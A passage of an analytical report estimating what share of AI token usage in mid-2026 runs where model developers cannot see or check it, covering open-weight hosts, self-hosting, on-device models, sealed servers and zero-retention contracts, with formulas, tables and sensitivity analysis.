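Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, publishes download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models on the site. Their cumulative downloads grew sixfold in a year, to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of those downloads and American models for 723 million.

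A "download" in this count is any request to the address that holds a model's files. Software companies often run automated tests, and some of these fetch a small model each time. A test that runs 50 times a day would add 18,250 downloads a year and generate almost no text, while a bank that downloads a large model once and uses it to process a billion tokens a day would add one. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, so a single download can serve thousands of customers.

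Small models dominate the counts partly for this reason. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three-quarters of the downloads. Qwen, which comes in many small sizes, had 942 million downloads by March 2026, far more than DeepSeek. But on OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, compared with 5.6 trillion for Qwen's.

The totals also depend on which models and websites one counts. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* cites more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, almost nine times Lambert and Brand's total. That figure may include image models, modified copies and downloads from Chinese sites. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers 851,000 models on Hugging Face, hundreds of times as many as Lambert and Brand track.

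Lambert and Brand argue that downloads still follow the same broad trends as other usage data. Downloads can therefore help show which countries' models are gaining popularity, but no one can reliably convert download counts into token counts.

### Bounding self-hosted use

Self-hosted models leave no public token count, but the hardware limits how much they can process:

tokens a day = servers × tokens per second per server × 86,400 × utilisation

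The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, and utilisation is the average fraction of a server's capacity in use. Suppose companies run open-weight models on 10,000 servers with eight AI chips each, and each server can process 20,000 tokens a second, counting both input and output. These servers could process at most 17.3 trillion tokens a day. At 25% utilisation, they would process 4.3 trillion.

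All three inputs are assumptions. Utilisation is probably low, because a single company's servers may sit idle at night, while a host can fill its servers with work from other customers. Speed varies with the size of the model, the chips and the software. Baseten, for example, got up to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar from Nvidia's Blackwell chips as from the previous generation. The number of servers is the hardest input to find, because companies rarely disclose what they run on their chips.

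Price is one reason to expect less self-hosting than hosted use. At 25% utilisation, one of these servers would process 432 million tokens a day. The server would cost $384 a day if chips rent for $2 an hour each, while the same tokens would cost about $30 at Fireworks' average of 7 cents per million. A company in this position would self-host only if it had another reason, such as keeping medical records on its own premises. A company with steadier demand or more cached input could process far more tokens per server, so the comparison doesn't rule out large self-hosted volumes.

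### The share developers can't see

The estimate below is for mid-2026 and combines usage from hosts, large clouds, self-hosting and China. It includes only usage on servers that the model's developer doesn't run.

The central estimate for hosts outside China starts with Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day and assumes that the other hosts combined handle half as much. The low estimate starts with the 30 trillion in Observer, halves it in case other companies don't count cached tokens the same way, and leaves out the smaller hosts. The high estimate assumes that the other hosts combined handle as much as Fireworks.

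Outside China, the self-hosting estimates assume 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 servers running at the same speed and utilisation as in the example. For China, the estimates subtract ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens from the national total and assume that 5%, 20% or 40% of the remainder runs on servers the model's developer doesn't control. The national total is 500 trillion tokens in the low and high columns and 340 trillion, the midpoint of the plausible range, in the central column.

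| Trillion tokens a day | Low | Central | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts outside China | 15 | 60 | 80 | Partly reported, partly assumed |
| Open-weight models on large clouds outside China | 1 | 5 | 20 | Assumed |
| Self-hosted outside China | 2 | 13 | 43 | Assumed |
| China, outside the developer's servers | 16 | 32 | 128 | Assumed share of a derived remainder |
| **Unseen open-weight usage** | **34** | **110** | **271** | Derived |
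| All usage | 745 | 601 | 782 | Derived |
| **Share of all usage** | **5%** | **18%** | **35%** | Derived |

The bottom row is a share of all AI usage, including closed models. Total usage is the sum of the first three rows and the earlier estimates for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and China, which leave out most open-weight usage elsewhere. The low column uses the highest estimates for those companies and China. The high column uses the lowest estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic but keeps China at 500 trillion, because a large unseen volume there requires a large national total.

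Most of the uncertainty comes from the hosts and China. With the other inputs at their central values, raising the hosts' volume from 15 to 80 trillion raises the share from 12% to 21%. Raising the unseen part of China's remaining usage from 5% to 40% raises the share from 14% to 24%. The number of self-hosted servers matters less, since varying it only changes the share from 17% to 22%.

The share was probably higher by November, since Fireworks was growing quickly. If the hosts' volume had risen to 2.5 times its central value, as Lambert expected for Fireworks, and all other usage had grown by half, the central estimate would be 23%.

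## Estimating use on phones, computers and sealed servers

A model running on someone's own phone or laptop usually leaves no log that anyone else can read, unlike a model on a host's servers. Nearly all of this usage is at level A. Hundreds of millions of people own a device that can run a model, but on-device use probably makes up less than 1% of the world's tokens.

### What runs on the device

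Apple, Google and Microsoft build small models into their software. On an iPhone, these models handle tasks such as summarising notifications and rewriting emails. Apple announced two new on-device models in June 2026. The smaller has 3 billion weights. The larger has 20 billion, so the phone keeps most of them in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Microsoft's Phi Silica does similar work on Windows computers with a suitable AI chip.

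Android runs Google's small model, Gemini Nano, through AICore, a system service that apps can share. According to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, desktop Chrome has also downloaded Gemini Nano since 2024, using up to 4 GB of storage. At first it needed a graphics chip, but Google (2025) extended it to ordinary processors in October 2025, so many more computers can now run it.

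People can also run an open-weight model of their choice by installing a program such as Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp. Ollama and LM Studio also offer models on servers, so a count of their users would overstate how many people run models locally.

### What the companies receive

| Software | Content that leaves the device | Other data the company may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device models | None | Unclear, but Apple has some measure of how many people use them |
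| Gemini Nano on Android | None | Unclear |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Summaries of suspicious web pages, for some users | Performance and general usage figures |
| Ollama, local models | None | App version, number of requests, models downloaded |
| LM Studio, local models | None | Model searches and downloads, update checks |
| llama.cpp, local models | None | None |

The rows for Ollama, LM Studio and Android rely on the companies' own descriptions. The first two come from Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) and LM Studio (2026), and the Android row comes from a Google help page quoted in Jetstream Blog's *オンデバイスAI「Android AICore(Gemini Nano)」とは?*.

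Chrome is the exception in the table because of how it detects scams. When a web page does something typical of a fake technical-support site, such as trying to lock the keyboard, Chrome gives the page's text to Gemini Nano, which infers the page's purpose (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025, *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*). If the user has turned on Enhanced Protection, Chrome sends the model's output to Google's servers, where Google's software checks it to determine whether to show a warning. That check puts this small part of Chrome's usage at level B or higher. WhatsApp's optional scam detector also runs on the phone, but Meta gets no automatic report of what it finds (Meta, 2026).

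Chrome's settings page used to say that its local models worked "without sending your data to Google servers". heise online's *Chrome* confirmed in May 2026 that Chrome 148 had dropped those words. The blog That Privacy Guy argues that either the promise was false, Google was about to break it, or its lawyers didn't want to defend it. The promise was at least partly false, since Chrome had been sending summaries for Enhanced Protection users for a year. That doesn't mean Google collects everything the model reads. But websites can now use Chrome's model too and send its answers to their own servers, so Google could receive the answers produced on its own websites.

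### Counting from the devices up

With no published token count for these models, an estimate has to start from the number of devices:

tokens a day = devices able to run the model × share active that day × requests per active device × tokens per request

Counterpoint Research's *Apple Has Shipped Over 450 million Apple Intelligence-Capable iPhones* (2026) covers shipments up to the end of March. Some of those phones are no longer in use, and others have the AI features turned off. As a rough discount, the low estimate includes only 86% of the 450 million, or 387 million, based on the adoption rate in iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones* (2026). Google (2026) reported in April that Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices. The two figures add up to 527 million.

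The central estimate includes all 450 million iPhones and the same 140 million Android devices. It adds an assumed 210 million computers and tablets, since Apple also supports iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, and Chrome runs Gemini Nano on other computers.

The high estimate counts about 1 billion GenAI smartphones and an assumed 500 million computers and tablets, for a total of 1.5 billion devices. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025) projected that cumulative shipments of these phones would pass 1 billion by the third quarter of 2026. A memory shortage has since hurt phone sales, but Counterpoint's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) implies about 486 million more shipments this year, so the total should still come close to 1 billion. The phone figure appears only in the high estimate because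 some of these phones may send most of their AI requests to servers.

The share of devices active each day is harder to estimate. According to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026), Apple told investors in January that a majority of users with enabled iPhones were actively using Apple Intelligence. That majority could include people who rewrite one email a month, and some of the features run on servers rather than on the phone. Counterpoint Research also sees a "clear gap" between phones that can run AI features and phones whose owners regularly use them, so the daily share is probably below half.

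| Input | Low | Central | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices with a built-in model | 527 million | 800 million | 1.5 billion | Partly reported, partly assumed |
| Share active on a given day | 20% | 40% | 50% | Assumed |
| Requests per active device | 3 | 8 | 20 | Assumed |
| Tokens per request | 300 | 500 | 800 | Assumed |
| Built-in models, trillion tokens a day | 0.09 | 1.3 | 12 | Derived |
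| Chats in programs such as Ollama, trillion tokens a day | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | Assumed |
| Coding agents on local models, trillion tokens a day | 0.14 | 1.4 | 14 | Assumed |
| **All on-device use, trillion tokens a day** | **0.2** | **2.8** | **27** | Derived |
| **Share of all usage** | **0.04%** | **0.5%** | **4%** | Derived |

The central column is based on 320 million devices (40% of 800 million) handling 8 requests a day each. That makes 2.56 billion requests a day, or 1.28 trillion tokens at 500 tokens per request. The row for chats is based on 1 million people using 5,000 tokens a day each in the first case, 5 million using 20,000 in the second, and 20 million using 50,000 in the third.

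The bottom row adds each total to the 601 trillion tokens a day in the central estimate for all other usage in mid-2026. On-device use is tiny by comparison mainly because data-centre use has grown so quickly. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that Google's products processed only 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, or about 0.3 trillion a day. The central on-device estimate is nine times that daily figure.

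### Why so many users produce so few tokens

In the central estimate, 320 million devices are active each day, compared with roughly 200 million daily users of the Doubao app. But ByteDance's Doubao models process 180 trillion tokens a day, about 140 times as many as the built-in models on those devices. Some of the difference comes from video and from other companies that use Doubao models, and some from most on-device requests being very short. Summarising a notification takes a few hundred tokens, while an agent on a server may reread 100,000 tokens of history before each step.

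Software makers also limit local models to save battery and memory. Bawa and colleagues say Chrome runs its scam check sparingly, counts the tokens and enforces a quota. These limits may loosen, since Google says the next version of Gemini Nano is up to four times as fast and uses up to 60% less battery.

If the average request to a data centre uses 10,000 tokens, the 601 trillion tokens processed there amount to about 60 billion requests. Built-in models would then handle 4% of all requests but only 0.2% of all tokens. Their share of users would be larger. If a billion people used a model in a data centre that day, about a third as many would have used one on a device, and many would have done both.

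### Coding agents that run for hours

A coding agent on a local model could use thousands of times as many tokens as a phone. Ollama can start Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex and connect it to a local model, according to Real Python's *Ollama*. Real Python's *LM Studio* says that LM Studio can also accept requests in the formats that OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs use. A programmer could therefore run Claude Code with Alibaba's Qwen on a workstation, and neither Anthropic nor Alibaba would receive the requests to the model.

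If the workstation averages 500 tokens a second, counting input and output, for eight hours, it processes 14.4 million tokens, as many as 3,600 active phones use in the central estimate. The table assumes 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million such workstations.

The number of workstations has more effect on the central result than any plausible change in the number of phones. Raising the number of workstations from 10,000 to 1 million increases on-device use from 0.3% to 2.6% of all usage. If a million workstations ran agents around the clock, the share would reach 7%.

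The local share could also be too low because the figure of 500 tokens a second leaves out cached input. If companies count cached input in their own totals, a fair comparison might require multiplying the agents' tokens by ten. That would raise the central estimate of the local share from 0.5% to about 2.6%.

### Sealed servers

Some requests need a larger model than a phone can run. For these, Apple uses Private Cloud Compute, servers designed so that even Apple can't read what they process. Meta's Private Processing does the same for WhatsApp features such as summaries of unread messages, which would otherwise expose end-to-end encrypted chats to Meta.

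Both designs use remote attestation, with the phone checking the server before it sends anything:

1. When the server starts, a security chip records a digital fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. The chip signs the list with a secret key that the server's operator can't extract.
2. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. The company also publishes a record of that software, so outsiders can inspect it.
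3. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can open it.
4. The server decrypts the request in protected memory, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the text.

Attestation proves only which software is running, so someone still has to check that software for flaws or hidden ways to copy data out. For this reason, Apple publishes the programs and gives security researchers access to working servers.

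Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the system to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple doesn't own those machines, which creates another risk, such as that a dishonest supplier might install a tampered chip. Apple therefore keeps a permanent record of all the hardware, and for the most sensitive components it requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers. The full protections were due to arrive gradually over the summer, so early requests may have had weaker guarantees. InfoQ (2026) adds that Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's and hasn't disclosed the capacity of either.

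Sealed servers belong at level A or B on the visibility scale. Apple mentions "guardrail models" that help its AI handle sensitive content. Usage is at level B if one of these models checks requests on the server, and at level A if nothing checks them. The same guardrail on a phone would leave usage at level A, since the user's phone runs it and Apple learns nothing. Sealed servers count toward the broad unseen share at either level.

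Apple controls the software on its sealed servers, so it could add an alert like the one in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. It couldn't easily do so in secret, because researchers could find the change in the published programs.

The estimate for Apple's sealed servers starts from the same 450 million iPhones. If a quarter of them send three requests of 2,000 tokens a day, they use 0.7 trillion tokens a day. If Meta's system handles as much as Apple's, the total is 1.4 trillion a day, or 0.2% of all usage. The share falls to 0.01% if a tenth of the phones send one request of 1,000 tokens a day, and rises to 2% if half of them send ten requests of 3,000 tokens.

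These figures are for mid-2026, before Apple released its new version of Siri, which can carry out tasks for the user. If 100 million people each gave it one 100,000-token task a day, Apple's servers would process 10 trillion tokens a day for Siri alone.

Sealed servers can also run open-weight models from other developers. DuckDuckGo offers OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B through a host called Tinfoil, which can't read the requests. Sealing the server doesn't change the unseen share, since hosted use of these models is at level A anyway. But it prevents the host from noticing misuse and reporting it, as an ordinary host might.

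### Where the risk differs

A token generated on a phone probably carries less risk than one generated on a sealed server. Apple uses its most capable server model for complex reasoning and for operating other software. A bad notification summary can mislead someone, but a model that can send messages or change files can do more damage before anyone notices.

The gap in ability between phone and server models may also be growing. In Apple's June 2026 tests, human graders preferred the new small on-device model's answers to its predecessor's on 45.6% of text prompts, and preferred the predecessor's on 23.3%. For Apple's main server model, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. These results suggest that the server model improved more over the year, but they don't measure the gap directly because Apple compared each model only with its own predecessor.

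A workstation can run much stronger models than a phone. If each weight takes half a byte, Gemma 4 31B needs about 16 GB of memory and gpt-oss-120b about 60 GB. Google's most advanced phone features require a phone with 12 GB, which other apps share. The workstation's owner can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, then leave it running all night with no account for anyone to suspend. Even if local agents use a small share of the world's tokens, they could account for a larger share of serious misuse.

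## Combining the channels into a range

Adding the channel estimates together would double-count usage that appears in more than one of them. Suppose a bank spends $100 on Claude, all of it under zero-retention terms and $60 of it through Amazon Bedrock. Counting $60 as cloud resale and $100 as zero-retention usage would give $160 of unseen usage out of $100 of spending.

### One row for each token

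The remedy is to classify each token by where the model ran, and to look at the contract only if it ran on the developer's own servers. The bank's $60 then counts as cloud resale and the other $40 as ZDR. The bank's storage terms with Amazon don't matter for the $60, since Anthropic couldn't read those requests anyway.

The same rule covers open-weight models that cloud providers sell. If a retailer uses a DeepSeek model on Amazon's cloud, the usage could count as cloud resale or as open-weight usage. Here it counts as open-weight, so the cloud row contains only closed models.

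The estimate uses the hosts' totals and leaves out the routers' totals, because including both would count routed requests twice. OpenRouter handled 8.3 trillion tokens a day in July, and adding these to the hosts' volume would raise the worldwide strict share by about one percentage point.

| Row | What it includes | What belongs elsewhere | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the user's device | Any model on a phone, laptop or workstation | Models on a company's servers | A |
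| Open-weight model on someone else's server | Hosts, clouds and companies that run their own copy | The developer's own app and API | A |
| Closed model that a cloud runs | Claude on Bedrock, OpenAI's models at Microsoft | Claude at Microsoft, which Anthropic runs | A |
| Sealed server | Apple's and Meta's private systems | Open-weight models on a sealed host | A or B |
| Developer's server, text discarded | ZDR contracts, Gemini on Google Cloud | ZDR customers of other clouds | B |
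| Developer's server, text stored but closed to staff | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options | The same customer's ordinary chats | C |
| Developer's server, text stored | Consumer apps and ordinary API traffic | Nothing further | D |

The table sorts tokens rather than customers because one customer can belong in several rows. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than half of Anthropic's larger customers used both its developer platform and one of its own apps in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30% in the last quarter of 2025.

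### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Anthropic is the easiest developer to estimate, because its IPO filing separates cloud sales from direct sales. With revenue standing in for usage:

broad unseen share = 0.48*c* + 0.52*bz*

Cloud sales made up 48% of revenue and direct sales 52%, according to Hindustan Times. The fraction of cloud sales that Anthropic can't see is *c*. The fraction of direct sales that are metered, meaning customers pay by use instead of by subscription, is *b*, and the fraction of those metered sales under ZDR is *z*. The formula treats all subscriptions as visible to Anthropic. The strict share leaves out ZDR traffic, which Anthropic's classifiers still check, so it is 0.48*c*.

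Anthropic's accounts for 2025 show revenue of about $4.6 billion, of which $3.8 billion was metered and $2.16 billion came through cloud providers, according to Business Standard. Direct sales were therefore about $2.44 billion. If all the cloud sales were metered, about $1.64 billion of the direct sales were metered, so *b* was about 0.67.

The filing gives neither *c* nor *z*, so we have to assume values for both. Suppose Anthropic sees almost none of the usage sold through cloud providers, and a quarter of metered direct sales are under ZDR. With *c* = 0.95, *b* = 0.7 and *z* = 0.25, the broad share is 55%. More cautious values (*c* = 0.8, *b* = 0.6, *z* = 0.1) give 42%, and higher ones (*c* = 1, *b* = 0.8, *z* = 0.5) give 69%.

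Newer accounts allow a better estimate of *b*. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts metered revenue at $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of the total. If all of the clouds' 48% was metered, metered direct sales were 31% of revenue. Dividing that by direct sales' 52% share gives a *b* of 0.60, assuming the third quarter resembled the first half.

The evidence on *c* is mixed, but two points support a high *c* for models that clouds run. First, *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, by TomAnthony, quotes a June announcement in which AWS warned that customers' data would leave its security boundary if they accepted the storage rule for Fable 5. Other Claude traffic on Bedrock therefore presumably stayed inside that boundary. Second, Anthropic says it detects child sexual abuse images on its "first-party services", which suggests that it doesn't do the same on the clouds'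 copies of Claude.

But some cloud sales are for products that Anthropic runs itself, such as the Claude app. The earlier values of 60%, 80% and 95% for the share that clouds run are still assumptions, but they account for these products, so they are better values for *c* than 0.95 alone.

Fable 5 hardly changes *c* for this period. It went on sale on 9 June, and Anthropic soon disabled it for all customers because of US export restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). If Fable made up a tenth of June's cloud sales, and June made up a quarter of cloud sales for the half-year, Anthropic could have seen at most 2.5% of the half-year's cloud sales through Fable. That would lower the unseen share by about one percentage point.

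For *z*, the earlier breakdown of customers gives 0.24, and its low and high assumptions give 0.08 and 0.55.

| Values used | *c* | *b* | *z* | Strict share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, low | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 38% | 42% |
| Initial, middle | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 46% | 55% |
| Initial, high | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 48% | 69% |
| Revised, low | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 29% | 31% |
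| **Revised, middle** | **0.80** | **0.60** | **0.24** | **38%** | **46%** |
| Revised, high | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 46% | 63% |

Customer size doesn't put a useful limit on *z*. Customers spending at least $100,000 a year brought in 74% of first-half revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. Even if all cloud sales went to these customers, their direct purchases would still make up 26% of revenue. Most metered direct sales could therefore come from companies large enough to negotiate, but the accounts don't show how many of them negotiated.

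A single contract could noticeably change the result, since five customers bring in about a quarter of revenue. If one of them accounted for 5% of revenue, all from metered direct purchases, it would represent 16% of metered direct sales. The broad share would be five percentage points higher if that customer had ZDR than if it didn't.

The value of *b* is probably a little too high for this purpose. Sacra says that large companies on Claude's enterprise plan pay for seats and then for usage at API rates, so employees' chats count as metered even though the chat app can't have ZDR. If such chats made up a fifth of metered direct sales, and *z* applied only to the rest, ZDR would contribute 6 percentage points instead of 7.5.

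Revenue also leaves out free Claude users, and Anthropic can check all of their chats. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access used up to $640 million of computing in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.38 billion for paying customers. If usage is proportional to spending on computing, including free use at that upper limit lowers the broad share from 46% to 36%.

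Converting revenue to tokens has a smaller effect. If a dollar spent on models that clouds run buys three quarters as many tokens as a dollar spent elsewhere, as assumed earlier, the middle estimate for paid usage is about 32% strict and 40% broad.

### The whole market in tokens

A worldwide estimate needs a few more inputs, because developers also discard text for reasons other than ZDR contracts. For example, Gemini traffic on Google Cloud is at level B under ordinary terms. Google's APIs handled about 27 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, but Google hasn't said how that traffic was split between Google Cloud and its service for independent programmers, which stores text. The table below assumes that Google Cloud's share was 30%, 60% or 90%.

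Chinese developers' own business traffic is a larger gap. IDC's count of tokens on Chinese public clouds covered about 9% of the national total in 2025. If developers discarded the text of roughly half of that traffic, about 5% of usage on their servers would be at level B. The low estimate is zero, and the high estimate is 20% because IDC may have missed a good deal of business use.

All figures are for mid-2026. The overall totals use 107 trillion tokens a day for Google, 61 trillion for OpenAI and 15 trillion for Anthropic. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are midpoints of earlier ranges. China's total is 340 trillion in the central column and 500 trillion in the other two, as in the open-weight estimate.

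For closed models that clouds run, the table combines Claude with OpenAI's models. The clouds' share of Claude's tokens is 17%, 32% or 51%, and their share of OpenAI's is 2%, 5% or 10%.

The next-to-last column shows how much of the central estimate another company, such as a host or cloud provider, could check. It leaves out employers that log their own staff's use.

| Trillion tokens a day | Low | Central | High | Central part another company could check | Status |
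|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, hosts outside China | 15 | 60 | 80 | 60 | Partly reported |
| Open-weight, large clouds outside China | 1 | 5 | 20 | 5 | Assumed |
| Open-weight, self-hosted outside China | 2 | 13 | 43 | 0 | Assumed |
| Open-weight, China, outside developers' servers | 16 | 32 | 128 | 16 | Assumed |
| Closed models that clouds run | 4 | 8 | 14 | 8 | Partly derived |
| On users' devices | 0.2 | 3 | 27 | 0 | Mostly assumed |
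| **Strict unseen usage** | **38** | **121** | **312** | **89** | Derived |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0 | Assumed part of a reported volume |
| Chinese developers' discarded text | 0 | 15 | 74 | 0 | Assumed |
| ZDR at OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | 5 | 13 | Unknown | Mostly assumed |
| Sealed servers | 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 0 | Assumed |
| **Broad unseen usage** | **48** | **158** | **437** | **At least 89** | Derived |
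| All usage | 701 | 605 | 867 | | Derived |
| **Strict share of all usage** | **5%** | **20%** | **36%** | **15%** | Derived |
| **Broad share of all usage** | **7%** | **26%** | **50%** | **At least 15%** | Derived |

In the central estimate, developers don't check about a fifth of the world's tokens at all, and they check and then discard another 6%. They store nearly all the rest in a form their staff can read if software flags it. Level C was close to zero because the new systems for monitoring customer-held data weren't available yet. The table counts sealed servers at level B, but moving them to level A would add only 0.2 percentage points to the strict share.

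About three quarters of the strict unseen usage runs on the servers of a host or cloud provider that could check it. The remaining 32 trillion tokens a day, about 5% of all usage, run on devices or on an organisation's own servers. The split for China is a guess, with half of the usage on hosts' servers and half in places such as banks' own data centres.

Even these companies can't always review old requests. Sacra says American hosts such as Fireworks offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 with zero data retention.

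Anthropic's broad share is much higher than the worldwide figure, mainly because the company sells so much through clouds and has a smaller consumer business than OpenAI or Google. ChatGPT and Google's consumer products add many tokens at level D. Leaving out the 80 trillion daily tokens from Google's own products, such as search, would raise the worldwide strict share from 20% to 23% and the broad share from 26% to 30%.

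Leaving out China changes the result even more. About a third of tokens elsewhere are unseen in the strict sense and 42% in the broad sense. Hosts of open-weight models account for most of this. Their 60 trillion tokens a day are 10% of the world's total but 23% of the total outside China.

Phones would be the main unseen channel if we counted people instead of tokens. With 320 million active devices and a hypothetical billion data-centre users a day, devices would account for 24% of users but only 0.5% of tokens. The 24% counts anyone who uses both as two users.

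### Why the extremes are too wide

The low and high columns are possible but very unlikely, because each would require every input to be wrong in the same direction. If each of the table's ten channels independently has a 5% chance of being at or below its low value, the chance that all ten are is 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion.

Some errors cancel out. If hosts outside China handled only 35 trillion tokens a day instead of 60 trillion, the strict share would be 17%. But if companies also ran 30 trillion a day on their own servers instead of 13 trillion, the share would be back up to 19%.

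Random draws, also called Monte Carlo simulation, take this into account:

1. For each channel, a computer picks a random value, usually near the central estimate and only occasionally near the low or high one.
2. It adds up the values and divides the unseen usage by all usage.
3. It repeats this, say, 10,000 times and sorts the results.
4. After the lowest 5% and the highest 5% are dropped, the rest form a 90% range.

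You can work out roughly the same range by hand by changing one input at a time to its low value and noting how far the share falls each time. The square root of the sum of the squared falls is the combined fall, which gives the lower end of the range. Doing the same with the high values gives the upper end. For example, if one input lowers the share by 3 percentage points and another lowers it by 4, the combined fall is 5 points instead of 7.

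If the low and high values mark each input's own 90% range, the shortcut gives these results:

| Share | All low or all high values | Shortcut for random draws | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, strict | 5% to 36% | 12% to 28% | 20% |
| Worldwide, broad | 7% to 50% | 18% to 37% | 26% |
| Anthropic by revenue, broad | 31% to 63% | 35% to 58% | 46% |

The shortcut assumes the inputs are independent, and some probably aren't. If open-weight models are more popular than the central estimate implies, usage should be higher at hosts, large clouds and companies with their own servers. Raising and lowering the non-China estimates for these three channels together widens the strict range to between 10% and 30%.

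Some of the channel ranges may also be too wide, because each endpoint combines all of the channel's low assumptions or all of its high ones. The high value for on-device use, for instance, requires more devices, more requests per device, longer requests and more coding agents all at once. Drawing each of those assumptions at random would narrow the channel's range before it goes into the worldwide total.

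The ranges don't cover mistakes in the method. If hosts count tokens differently from Google, drawing more random numbers won't reveal it.

### The inputs that matter most

The following table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Strict share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts outside China, trillion tokens a day | 15 to 80 | 14% to 23% | 20% to 28% |
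| Part of other Chinese usage outside developers' servers | 5% to 40% | 16% to 25% | 22% to 31% |
| Part of Chinese developers' own traffic they discard | 0% to 20% | 20% | 24% to 34% |
| Self-hosted outside China, trillion tokens a day | 2 to 43 | 19% to 24% | 25% to 30% |
| On users' devices, trillion tokens a day | 0.2 to 27 | 20% to 23% | 26% to 29% |
| Closed models that clouds run, trillion tokens a day | 4 to 14 | 19% to 21% | 25% to 27% |
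| ZDR at OpenAI and Anthropic, trillion tokens a day | 2 to 13 | 20% | 26% to 27% |

("Other Chinese usage" means China's total minus ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day.)

The volume at hosts and the location of open-weight models in China affect the strict share most. The broad share depends at least as much on what Chinese developers discard, for which there is no direct evidence. If ByteDance published a retention policy and the volume of traffic it covers, that could improve the worldwide estimate more than complete ZDR figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

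Raising China's total volume from 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens a day leaves the strict share at 20%, because the estimate assumes that a fifth of the added tokens are unseen, about the same as the world average. The share stays at 20% only if the added usage comes from companies other than ByteDance. If it were all Doubao usage on ByteDance's servers, the strict share would fall.

For Anthropic alone, the cloud and ZDR assumptions matter about equally. Raising *c* from 0.60 to 0.95 increases the broad share from 36% to 53%, and raising *z* from 0.08 to 0.55 increases it from 41% to 56%. The same change in *z* increases the worldwide broad share by less than half a percentage point, because Anthropic's models handle only about 2% of the world's tokens.

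### A check against computing capacity

Every token takes computing time, so the chips a company can afford limit how many tokens it can process. Some of the token counts can be checked against this limit.

Anthropic's spending provides a test of the method. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The $2.38 billion for paying customers is about $13 million a day.

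The earlier self-hosting estimate was based on the assumption that an eight-chip server rents for $384 a day and processes 20,000 tokens a second when busy. At that price, $13 million a day would rent about 34,000 servers. If they were busy a quarter of the time, they would process about 15 trillion tokens a day, the middle of the 10 to 20 trillion estimated for Anthropic in May.

The match is partly luck. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so its average volume over the half-year should have been lower than in May. Its models may also run slower than assumed, and its chips may cost more or less than $2 an hour. The $2.38 billion may or may not include the servers on which Amazon and Google run Claude. Still, the spending and token estimates are at least compatible.

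Fireworks does not pass the same test as easily. Its revenue in July was about $2.7 million a day, enough to rent about 7,000 of these servers. Even if they were busy all the time, they would process only 12 trillion tokens a day, less than a third of the 40 trillion the company reported.

The reported figure could still be correct, because caching, smaller models and faster chips would all reduce the number of servers needed, and a company with investors' money can spend more on chips than it earns. But the gap suggests that a typical Fireworks token takes much less computing than a token on the estimate's standard server.

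If only 30% of the hosts' reported tokens were comparable with other companies' tokens, the hosts' volume would fall from 60 trillion to 18 trillion a day. The worldwide strict share would fall from 20% to 14%, and the broad share from 26% to 21%. Google and ByteDance may count cached tokens too. If so, their totals would also need reducing, and the shares would fall by less.

The check is too loose to test the worldwide total. At the assumed speed, serving 605 trillion tokens a day to users would require 11 million chips if they were busy a quarter of the time, or 3 million if they were always busy. Anthropic spent at most 34% of its computing bill on serving users, including free users. If every company divided its chips the same way, the world would need between 8 million and 33 million chips in total. The upper figure is four times the lower one, even before allowing for differences in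 chip speed or model size.

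## How the share changed from 2023 to 2026

The worldwide estimates for mid-2026 are 20% (strict) and 26% (broad). Comparing them with earlier years requires the same definitions and formula for every year, because a change in method can look like a change in usage. For example, if a 2023 figure left out Claude sold through Amazon and a 2026 figure included it, the unseen share would seem to rise even if usage had not changed.

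### Mix effects and rule effects

The unseen share can change because usage moves between channels (a mix effect) or because a channel becomes more or less visible (a rule effect). If wᵢ is channel i's share of usage and uᵢ is its unseen fraction, both in the starting year, the change in the total is:

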